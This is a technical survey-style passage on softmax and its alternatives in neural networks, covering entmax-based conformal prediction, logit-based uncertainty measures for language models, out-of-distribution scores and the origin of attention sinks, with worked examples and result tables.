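The answers to which entmax gives nonzero probability also form a prediction set, and raising the temperature adds answers to it one at a time. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (Campos, Cálem et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction to choose the temperature so that this set contains the correct answer at the desired rate.

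The analysis starts from the temperature at which each answer enters the support. For sparsemax, this temperature is the sum of the gaps between the answer's score and every higher score. With the scores (1, 0.6, −0.5), the second answer enters at 0.4 and the third at 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6. For 1.5-entmax, the temperature is half the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, which gives 0.2 and about 0.93 for the same two answers.

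These temperatures can serve as nonconformity scores. With 99 labelled examples and a coverage target of 90%, the developer computes the temperature at which each example's true answer enters the support, then chooses the 90th smallest. When the network uses that temperature on new inputs, the answers with nonzero probability form a conformal set.

As α approaches 1, the score becomes the gap between an answer's logit and the highest logit, which Campos and colleagues call the log-margin. The resulting set contains every answer whose softmax probability is at least a certain fraction of the highest. The threshold no longer corresponds to a temperature, because softmax never assigns an answer zero probability.

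The guarantee applies to the set of nonzero answers, not to their individual probabilities. At a temperature of 2, sparsemax turns the example scores into (0.6, 0.4, 0). If conformal prediction chose that temperature for 90% coverage, the correct answer would be among the nonzero ones in 90% of cases overall, but answers given a probability of 0.6 might be right more or less than 60% of the time.

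Campos and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online posts sorted by topic. The classifiers were right 74% to 86% of the time. They compared the entmax scores with the common softmax score described above and with RAPS, a regularized version of adaptive prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how adaptive prediction sets rank answers by probability and include them until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold.

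All the methods came close to their coverage targets, as the theory predicts. Average coverage was between 0.895 and 0.902 for a target of 90%, and between 0.988 and 0.991 for 99%. Set size is the more useful comparison because smaller sets are more informative. The common softmax score and a version of entmax with α tuned for small sets did best on almost all tasks, with tuned entmax ahead on the newsgroup posts. Sparsemax generally produced larger sets, especially at high coverage.

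The ImageNet results, for 30,000 test images in 1,000 classes, show how the methods differ:

| Score | Sets with at most one answer (90% target) | Coverage of those sets | Coverage of sets with 4 to 6 answers (90% target) | Sets with more than 10 answers (99% target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus softmax probability | 65% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 28% |
| RAPS | 58% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Log-margin | 72% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 25% |
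| 1.5-entmax | 70% | 0.93 | 0.73 | 52% |
| Sparsemax | 66% | 0.94 | 0.62 | 99% |
| Entmax with tuned α | 67% | 0.94 | 0.64 | 29% |

Sets of four to six answers, which normally indicate a difficult image, contained the right class much less often than the 90% target. For sparsemax, sets of this size contained it only 62% of the time. Campos and colleagues report that the log-margin, which uses softmax, stayed closest to 90% coverage across sets of all sizes.

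The classes that entmax gives nonzero probability can form a reliable answer set, but the experiments don't show that this set is generally better than one obtained from softmax. They also don't test whether training with an entmax loss helps, since the method can use the logits of any trained classifier.

### What breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when new inputs come from a different source than the labelled examples. A threshold calibrated in one hospital may give too little coverage in another, for the same reason that temperature scaling fails there.

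The guarantee can also fail when the data stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated first, then changed only the language model's softmax temperature and quantization (storing weights with less precision to save memory). The study covered eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, four benchmarks and 12 combinations of settings.

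In one test on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the models ran with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5. Average coverage was 0.902 when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used one of the other 11 combinations of settings, coverage fell to 0.639 on average and to 0.508 in the worst case.

Lowering the temperature can push the true answer's probability below a fixed threshold. If the true answer's logit is 2 below that of the only other option, softmax gives the true answer a probability of 0.27 at a temperature of 2, but only 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. A threshold that admits answers above 0.2 would include it in the first case and exclude it in the second. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that coverage failed mostly at low temperatures and that aggressive quantization made the failures worse. The effect varied widely, and in some cases coverage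 was higher than intended.

They did not test entmax scores, which would have the same weakness. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scaled logits and so doubles every entmax score, which would push more true answers above an unchanged threshold. However, a developer who knew about the change could recover the original sets exactly by doubling the threshold. A cut-off on softmax probabilities can't be corrected this simply, because temperature affects the probabilities differently for each input.

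If the settings may change without warning, a developer can calibrate a threshold for each combination and always use the highest. This preserves the guarantee but produces larger sets.

Free-form answers add another difficulty because the system can't list every possible answer and must choose from a limited number of candidates. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that coverage cannot exceed the share of questions that have a correct answer among the candidates. If the model produces no correct candidate for a quarter of the questions, no threshold can give 90% coverage. Exact zeros could make this worse, since a model never samples an answer with zero probability, no matter how many candidates it generates.

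### Tests on larger language models

The case for zeros is stronger when a language model generates long texts. Suppose softmax gives nonsensical tokens a combined probability of 0.1% at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of sampling at least one is 63%. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that uncertainty in generated text grows as the text gets longer, although it should match the model's logarithmic loss. Developers usually respond by excluding low-probability tokens during generation, but this also removes some tokens that people would have used, which worsens the logarithmic loss.

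Martins and colleagues argue that a model should learn during training which words to give zero probability. In their tests, people found stories and conversations from entmax models more engaging and coherent than those from other methods.

Roulet and colleagues tested entmax at a larger scale as part of their work on f-divergence losses. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of web text. With the 1.5-entmax loss, it predicted the next token correctly 48.70% of the time, practically the same as with cross-entropy (48.66%) and more often than with the sparsemax loss (46.75%). On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 77.56% with 1.5-entmax and 76.87% with cross-entropy. Both sparse losses did better than cross-entropy when the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, T5, to summarize news articles. They reported no measure of calibration for any of these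 models.

Roulet and colleagues also found that models trained with a sparse loss wrote equally good summaries whether they generated text with the matching sparse function or with ordinary softmax. Similar summary quality does not mean that the two functions give equally reliable probabilities. Suppose the right token's logit is 2 higher than that of each of 32,000 other tokens. The 1.5-entmax loss is already zero, so it gives training no reason to widen the lead, and entmax assigns the right token a probability of 1. Softmax assigns it about 0.0002 because the small weights of the other tokens add up.

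Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TS2*, observed a milder form of this problem in Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model with the sparsemax loss and then applied softmax to its logits. On average, 55% of the probability went to tokens that sparsemax would have excluded. Adding a penalty on this probability during training reduced it to 7%.

The penalty also improved the model's answers. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each prompt, used an automated judge to pick the best, and compared it with a reply from GPT-4. The win rate was 33.1% with the penalty, 29.8% with cross-entropy, 13.5% with plain 1.5-entmax and 12.9% with plain sparsemax. The plain sparse losses probably scored low because the models switched to softmax for generation, since a model that used sparsemax for both training and generation had a competitive win rate.

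*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) presents switching from softmax in training to sparsemax in generation as a way to remove improbable tokens without a fixed cut-off. The switch may improve the text, but the new probabilities are not suitable as confidence estimates. For the same logit gap between two options, sparsemax gives the likelier one a higher probability than softmax does, so a model that was calibrated with softmax would become overconfident.

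Xu and colleagues describe the softmax probabilities from their method as calibrated, but they report no calibration measure such as ECE. Their evidence is that the model gave lower probabilities to the tokens it chose and produced more varied replies. Lower confidence improves calibration only if the model was overconfident, and only until confidence matches accuracy. Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, studied calibration in large language models and found that it deteriorated significantly after instruction tuning. They propose label smoothing as a remedy, which in its usual form leaves the softmax output in place.

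## What information about uncertainty does softmax discard?

Softmax discards one number, the common level of the logits. For example, (20, 18) and (30, 28) both become about (0.88, 0.12). One way to express the missing number is as the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

zᵢ = log pᵢ + log Z, where Z = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)

The logits (20, 18) and (30, 28) give the same softmax probabilities, but log Z, the log of the softmax denominator, is about 20.13 for the first pair and 30.13 for the second. If a model's logits tend to be higher on subjects it has learned more about, log Z carries information about epistemic uncertainty that nobody can recover from the probabilities.

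### Treating logits as evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that this loss matters for language models. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a US president, the most probable first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents. When they asked about the future of the universe, the model gave the one hypothesis it had learned with a high probability. Its answer to an unsolved physics problem therefore looks more reliable than its answer to an easy question when judged by probability.

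Training produces this pattern because each example has only one next token. An example that continues with "Barack" lowers the probability of "George", and one that continues with "George" lowers the probability of "Barack", even though both are acceptable. Sampling several responses and grouping them by meaning doesn't help, because Obama and Lincoln are different answers.

LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), a method from Ma and colleagues, uses the K largest logits at each position, α₁ to α_K, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. Its mean is the vector of α values divided by their total, α₀, and a larger total concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean. The total is meant to represent the amount of evidence. Ma and colleagues compare a question that appeared 3 times in training, with three different answers,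 to one that appeared 3,000 times with the same three answers. The probabilities could be equal in both cases, but there is far more evidence in the second.

LogTokU computes two quantities:

epistemic uncertainty = K / [(α₁ + 1) + … + (α_K + 1)]

aleatoric uncertainty = −Σ (αₖ/α₀) × [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

The second is the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the distribution. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. If the three largest logits are all 20, the epistemic uncertainty is 3/63, or about 0.05. If they are all 5, it is 3/18, or about 0.17. The aleatoric uncertainty is close to its maximum of 1.10 in both cases, because the three tokens are tied. The two quantities together give four combinations, which Ma and colleagues illustrate with LLaMA-2's answer to a medical question:

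| | Low epistemic uncertainty | High epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low aleatoric uncertainty | One clear choice, as in the fixed phrase "has been" | One suggestion with little behind it, such as repeating a drug name from earlier in the answer |
| High aleatoric uncertainty | Several suitable choices, as with a comma that other words could replace | No good candidate, as when the model recommends chromium for diabetes |

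The method treats only the last combination as unreliable. It scores each token as 1 divided by the product of the two uncertainties, and scores a response by averaging the scores of its least reliable tokens.

LogTokU restores the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, but it also replaces the softmax probabilities. For the logits (20, 18), softmax gives (0.88, 0.12), while the mean of LogTokU's Dirichlet distribution is (0.53, 0.47). The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.68, almost the maximum for two options, whereas the entropy of the softmax probabilities is 0.37. Any advantage LogTokU has over softmax could therefore come from the new probabilities, the restored level, or both.

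### Tests on language models

Ma and colleagues tested how well LogTokU separates right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They graded the answers with BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to reference answers, and separately with a Llama 3 model. The table compares LogTokU's AUROC with that of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities.

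| Model | Entropy (BLEURT) | LogTokU (BLEURT) | Entropy (judge) | LogTokU (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.591 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.590 | 0.619 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.563 | 0.567 |
| LLaMA3 3B | 0.686 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.611 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.553 | 0.610 |

LogTokU did better in every row, but its average lead fell from 0.055 to 0.028 when a model judged the answers. The lead also depends on how many tokens count towards a response's score. For LLaMA2 13B, it was 0.073 with the 25 least reliable tokens and 0.003 with all the response's tokens.

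In a second task, the models named the emotion in a tweet and could add a second label, but lost a point if that label was wrong. Adding it only when epistemic uncertainty was low gave the best score for all six models, beating the best alternative by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to sampled responses by grouping them by meaning and scoring each group by its average logit. Semantic entropy, a common measure of how much responses vary in meaning, is zero whenever all the samples agree, so consistent right and wrong answers get the same score. On questions where the samples agreed, Semantic Energy reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy.

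But an average logit is the average log-probability plus the average log Z, and the average log-probability alone might work as well. *Semantic Energy* uses only semantic entropy as a baseline, so its results don't show that log Z adds anything beyond the log-probability.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, did compare LogTokU with average log-probability, using three models and three question sets:

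| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | Log-probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| Fanar1-9B | LogTokU | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.666 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Log-probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LogTokU | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.565 |
| Gemma3-12B | Log-probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| Gemma3-12B | LogTokU | 0.489 | 0.611 | 0.791 |

LogTokU had the lower AUROC in seven of the nine comparisons, though one of those was nearly a tie. These mostly unfavourable results are the best evidence here on whether the method works on models other than the ones it was developed on.

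High logits can also accompany false answers. Zhou and colleagues gave the models passages that an AI had rewritten to mislead them, then examined questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage and incorrectly with one. They measured epistemic uncertainty on the most certain tokens of each response. It should have risen with the misleading passages, but it fell for Qwen and Gemma and changed little for Fanar. In one example, after a passage stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, Qwen named him as president with higher logits than it had given its earlier answer. The logits reflected how strongly the prompt supported the answer, much as the final-token probabilities of reasoning models reflect the preceding reasoning.

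Small classifiers trained on the models' hidden states generally separated right from wrong answers better than either method. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, explain why this is possible. A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, and the distribution over meanings depends on the token probabilities, so each step can lose information but not add any. Unlike LogTokU, the classifiers need training examples with known answers.

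### What sets the level of the logits?

The overall level of the logits can measure knowledge only if training gives it that role. But the components of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits, which is the prediction minus the target, always sum to zero. For example, if the predicted probabilities are (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and the first option is correct, the gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). Kim (2026) concludes in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* that shifting all the logits together doesn't change the cross-entropy, and that training on cross-entropy doesn't push them to shift together.

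Ma and colleagues claim the opposite. They rewrite cross-entropy as a loss from evidential deep learning, which does depend on the level, plus a term they say constrains the logits. But rewriting a loss doesn't change its value. If the first option is correct, shifting the logits from (20, 18) to (30, 28) raises the evidential part from 0.644 to 0.660 and lowers the other term by the same amount, from −0.517 to −0.533. The total is 0.127 both times.

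They also prove that a training step raises the sum of the K largest logits, provided that the right token is among them and the step acts on the logits directly. However, the other logits fall by the same total amount, so the proof doesn't show that the common level of the logits rises. The top tokens do rise relative to the rest of the vocabulary, but softmax probabilities also reflect that change.

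Because training changes the weights rather than the logits directly, the logits' overall level can still move as a side effect. A language model's mean logit is the dot product of the final hidden vector and the mean output embedding, which is the average of the tokens' weight vectors (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, 2026). Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the embeddings sum to zero, so their mean doesn't change. Under Adam, the usual optimizer, the updates don't sum to zero because Adam rescales them separately for each embedding, according to *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025). The mean embedding can then drift for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

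Developers also control the level on purpose, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The first should get a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds it to 128, it gets 0.091. Several remedies affect the level in different ways:

- Weight decay pulls the logits towards zero by shrinking the embeddings.
- Z-loss adds a penalty proportional to (log Z)². Its gradient doesn't sum to zero, so it acts on the level directly. If it brought log Z to zero for every token, each logit would equal its log-probability and softmax would discard nothing. The usual coefficient is only 0.0001, so some variation can remain.
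- Soft-capping, which Gemma 2 uses, replaces each logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30). The raw logits (20, 18) then give a top probability of 0.80 and (30, 28) give 0.71, so cross-entropy does respond to the raw level in such a model.

Stollenwerk and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to subtract the mean embedding from every output embedding. This makes the mean logit zero for every input without changing the probabilities or the loss, which shows why the level of the logits is not comparable across models.

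LogTokU's scores would change, however, and so could their order. Suppose the top two logits are (20, 18) for one question and (18, 16) for another, with K = 2. The epistemic uncertainties are 0.050 and 0.056, so the first answer looks better supported. If the mean logits were 8 and 2, subtracting them would give (12, 10) and (16, 14), with uncertainties of 0.083 and 0.063. The second answer would then look better supported, although the model's predictions would be unchanged.

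*Semantic Energy* acknowledges that logits behave like a measure of energy only because of constraints from initialization and regularization. The level of the logits may still be informative in a particular model, if familiar inputs happen to produce hidden vectors that align differently with the mean embedding than those from unfamiliar inputs. Centring the logits before computing LogTokU would show how much its performance depends on their level, but Ma and colleagues did not run that test.

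### Using another model's logits

Companies that sell access to closed models often don't release logits. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, use a small open model as a proxy. They fine-tune the proxy to imitate answers collected from the closed model, and train a second network to tell the two models' answers apart, which gives the proxy a further training signal. After fine-tuning, they feed each of the closed model's answers through the proxy and calculate LogTokU from the proxy's logits. This step needs only one answer per question. For the fine-tuning, 100 prompts with ten answers each were enough, though half of the prompts came from the evaluation tasks.

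With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 proxy, the AUROC for GPT-4's answers was 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on trivia. The best repeated-sampling methods scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58.

The fine-tuning contributed little of this. The proxy scored 0.778 on TruthfulQA without it and 0.808 with it. For two open models, Cui and colleagues could also compute LogTokU from the model's own logits, and the proxy did better in five of six comparisons. If the level of the logits measured what the larger model had learned, its own logits should have worked better. More likely, the proxy detects questions that are hard for many models, or answers that are unusual in some way. That can be useful for choosing which answers to check, but it would miss gaps in knowledge that are specific to the closed model.

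### Spotting unfamiliar images

Researchers have used the level of the logits for longer in image classification, to detect inputs unlike the training data. They compute a score for each image and flag the image if the score is too low. Three common scores need only the logits of an existing classifier:

- the maximum softmax probability
- the maximum logit
- the energy score, which is log Z

The maximum softmax probability does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The energy score, which is the log-sum-exp of the logits, is the quantity that softmax discards. The maximum logit combines the two, since it equals the energy score plus the logarithm of the maximum probability.

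*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced the energy score by comparing a familiar image with a photograph of a house number. The two images had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The paper reported that energy was the better score overall. According to *VOLTA* (2026), work from 2019 had already found that the maximum softmax probability scaled poorly to large, difficult datasets and that the maximum logit consistently beat it.

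Newer benchmarks show a smaller and less consistent advantage. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested five classifiers, each on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

| Classifier and training data | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
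| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.8 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.3 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | 85.0 | 85.2 | 84.0 |
| Average | 79.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 |

Energy beat the maximum probability by two to three points on the three convolutional networks but was slightly worse on both transformers, possibly because most vision transformers have a final LayerNorm, which may leave less information in the level of the logits. The level has a different weakness in ReLU networks, where logits can keep growing far from the training data.

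Yang and colleagues' own method, CORE, averaged 84.9 by using information that is largely absent from the logits. It splits the last hidden vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder perpendicular to it. For familiar images, the remainders within a class tend to point in a similar direction. CORE checks whether a new image's remainder does too, and adds the result to the energy score. The other classes' logits depend partly on the remainder, so logit-based scores can reflect some of this information. But ResNet-50's output layer maps a hidden vector of 2,048 entries to 1,000 logits, so it must lose information before softmax is applied.

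*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), more directly challenges the importance of the level. They observed that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar mean logits but differ in shape, with familiar images having one high logit and low values elsewhere. Their score, LogitGap, is the highest logit minus the average of the others. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change LogitGap, so it discards the level, as softmax does. Yet it did better than both the maximum logit and energy in their experiments.

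LogitGap can improve on the maximum probability without using the logits' overall level because the maximum probability also ignores much of what softmax keeps. For instance, the logits (10, 9, 0, 0) and (5, 3, 3, 3) have similar maximum probabilities, 0.73 and 0.71, but their LogitGap scores are 7 and 2. The full list of softmax probabilities is enough to compute both LogitGap scores, so a poor result for the maximum probability doesn't prove that normalization destroyed the useful information.

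*VOLTA* cites earlier work finding that many scores that beat the maximum probability at detecting unfamiliar images are worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones. A hospital that wants to catch both unfamiliar scans and misdiagnoses of familiar ones may therefore need two scores. The level of the logits can also supplement another method, as in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), which uses energy to adjust conformal prediction sets.

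### Training a network to output evidence

LogTokU's formulas come from evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018. Evidential deep learning trains a classifier to output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, whereas LogTokU reinterprets logits after training. Adding 1 to each amount of evidence gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and the epistemic uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of these parameters.

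With no evidence for any of three classes, the parameters are (1, 1, 1) and the uncertainty is 1. Parameters of (9, 2, 1) give average probabilities of (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) and an uncertainty of 0.25. Parameters of (90, 20, 10) give the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 0.025. A network's output could therefore show how much evidence supports a prediction.

It is hard to find a loss that trains the network to output the right amount of evidence. One version uses the negative logarithm of the average probability of the correct class. This loss is the same for outputs of (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10), so it doesn't train the network to prefer either amount of evidence. A separate regularization term penalizes large amounts of evidence, and the developer chooses its strength.

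Other versions average the loss over the whole Dirichlet distribution. This creates a different problem, because the network can lower its loss by becoming certain, however little data it has seen. Suppose it must forecast a fair coin. If its distribution treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average logarithmic loss is 1. If it is certain that the probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarizes proofs that the distributions that minimize evidential losses put all their density on a single point, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty.

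Regularization prevents this collapse, but the remaining uncertainty then depends on the regularization. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that the learned epistemic uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data, although more data should remove it by definition. The paper concludes that when the methods do well in practice, they do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) adds that the resulting measures are relative, so a value of 0.25 might be high for one network and low for another.

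Researchers who still use the approach tend to accept the theory and defend the results. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, had already called the version for numerical predictions a heuristic rather than exact uncertainty quantification. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* adopts that view and treats its results as a useful proxy for uncertainty. It rewards the network for spreading its confidence over several explanations that fit the data, and stops training early to keep the distribution from collapsing. Shen and colleagues suggest also accounting for uncertainty about the network's weights, which takes more computation.

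A developer who bases a fixed rule on such a heuristic, for example refusing to answer whenever epistemic uncertainty exceeds 0.2, needs to check the rule on held-out data. The criticism applies more strongly to LogTokU, which uses the evidential formulas on models trained without evidential regularization.

### Scoring each class separately

A simpler way to give the level a meaning is to replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class:

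pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

Softmax gives the logits (2, 1, 0) and (−4, −5, −6) the same probabilities, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). With sigmoids, each class is a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a cat?", so the outputs need not sum to one. Sigmoids give (0.88, 0.73, 0.5) for the first set of logits and (0.018, 0.007, 0.002) for the second. The second set of outputs can be read as "none of these", which softmax cannot express without an extra class. Softmax attention has a similar limitation, because a head's weights must sum to one even when every score is low.

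The usual loss for this design, called one-versus-rest, is a two-way cross-entropy for each class. Its gradient is again the probability minus the target, but the components no longer have to sum to zero. If the first class is correct and the logits are (2, 1, 0), the gradient is (−0.12, 0.73, 0.5), which sums to 1.11, so training pushes the overall level of the logits down. A logit of zero always means a probability of 0.5, so the level is comparable between models to the extent that they are calibrated.

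Using sigmoids doesn't solve the problem of the presidents. If "Barack" is the next token in 38% of the relevant training texts, the sigmoid with the lowest loss gives it 0.38, the same as softmax. Sigmoids would give every suitable name a high score only if the training data marked all the acceptable continuations of each text.

For the same reason, the ideal sigmoid outputs sum to one on familiar images when every training image belongs to exactly one class. The sum becomes informative if the training set also includes images that belong to none of the classes. If such images make up a third of a group that the network can't tell apart, the ideal outputs for each image in the group sum to two thirds.

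If the training set has no images from outside the known classes, the loss does not penalize high scores on unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on cats, dogs and horses learns a boundary that separates dogs from cats and horses, and it may give a fox a high score for "dog" because the fox falls on the same side of that boundary as dogs.

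## Why do attention heads put most of their weight on one uninformative token?

An attention head that uses softmax has to put its weight somewhere, even when no token is relevant. In trained language models, many heads then put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts attention regardless of its content.

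*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence token in a typical prompt. This token is a marker placed before the text, so it carries no information about what follows. These attention sinks also occur in other kinds of transformer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes them at separator tokens in the older language model BERT and at patches of plain background in vision transformers.

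*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of attention sinks that later studies have adopted. For each head, it averages the weight that the first token receives from all positions in a 64-token text. The head counts as having a sink if this average is above 0.3; evenly spread weights would average about 0.07. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means.

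### How a sink turns a head off

The main explanation is that a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing. The transformer adds a head's output, a weighted average of value vectors, to the running vector for the current token. If no token is relevant, the best output is often close to zero. Softmax cannot give every token a weight of zero, but it can put nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

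Suppose three tokens have the values 0.1, 10 and −4. Equal weights give an output of about 2.03. A weight of 0.98 on the first token and 0.01 on each of the others gives about 0.16, so the head barely changes the running vector.

In principle, large value vectors could cancel each other out instead, but a strong sink limits how much they can do so. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the length of the sink's value vector. For example, if the sink gets at least 95% of the weight, no value vector is longer than 1, and the output is no longer than 0.1, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.16 long.

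For example, Barbero and colleagues found that a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and on the beginning-of-sequence token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

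### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and became more pronounced as training continued. By the end, 18% of heads had one. Sinks emerged later and were weaker at lower learning rates, and they disappeared when the researchers greatly reduced the amount of training data.

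The first token seems to act as a "key bias", a fixed key that gets a high score from almost any query. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key vector is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which is enough to give it high scores. The token's value vector is also short.

To test this idea, they trained models with an extra key in every head and fixed the matching value at zero. The sink moved to the extra key in 73% of heads, and no head still had a sink on the first token. Validation loss was practically unchanged, at 3.72 compared with 3.73.

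Fewer heads used the extra key as a sink when the extra value was longer. At a length of 5, 44% of heads still did. At a length of 20, 1.5% did, and the first token was again a sink in 26% of heads. This is good evidence for the main explanation, under which an extra key is a useful sink only if attending to it adds little to the output.

### Removing the normalization

If sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one, removing that requirement should make them disappear. Gu and colleagues tested this with sigmoid attention, which computes each token's weight separately as a value between 0 and 1. Without normalization, all the weights can be close to zero at once. In another version, they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum so that they again added up to one.

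| Attention | Model size | Weights sum to one | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60 million | yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 60 million | no | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, normalized | 60 million | yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Softmax | 1 billion | yes | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid | 1 billion | no | 2.46% | 3.10 |

Removing normalization nearly eliminated sinks, and restoring it brought them back. The researchers divided the unnormalized models' weights by their sum only when measuring sinks, so the low percentages mean that the first token did not get a large share of the total weight, even when that total was small.

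Normalization matters most when the weights also cannot be negative. One variant used a form of normalization but allowed negative weights, and only 0.19% of its heads had a sink. Negative weights make it easier for values to cancel out, and this form of normalization also let the weights sum to less than one. The model's validation loss was higher, at 3.85.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Attention with positive, normalized weights produced more sink heads than attention without normalization or with negative weights. The paper emphasizes that softmax outputs tend to concentrate on a few options during training, which could explain why training arrives at a sink instead of a careful balance of many values. This explanation is compatible with the view that normalization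 creates the need for a sink.

### A task that requires a sink

These experiments show that models trained with softmax tend to develop sinks, but they leave open whether a different training method could avoid them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for at least one simple task, no training method can avoid sinks in a softmax model.

In this task, each sequence starts with a fixed first token, and one of the later tokens is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens from the second through the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. Similarly, the apostrophe head makes a large update in one situation and almost none in others.

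The theorem covers a single layer of softmax attention. If the layer's largest possible error is small enough, it must almost always put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the output there is its own value vector. The correct output is zero, so this value vector must be close to zero.
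2. Suppose an ordinary token receives substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. In a short sequence, there is nothing to cancel out its value, so its weight multiplied by its value must be close to zero. Adding more tokens can only lower its softmax weight, so the product is also close to zero in longer sequences. Since the weight is substantial, the value must be tiny.
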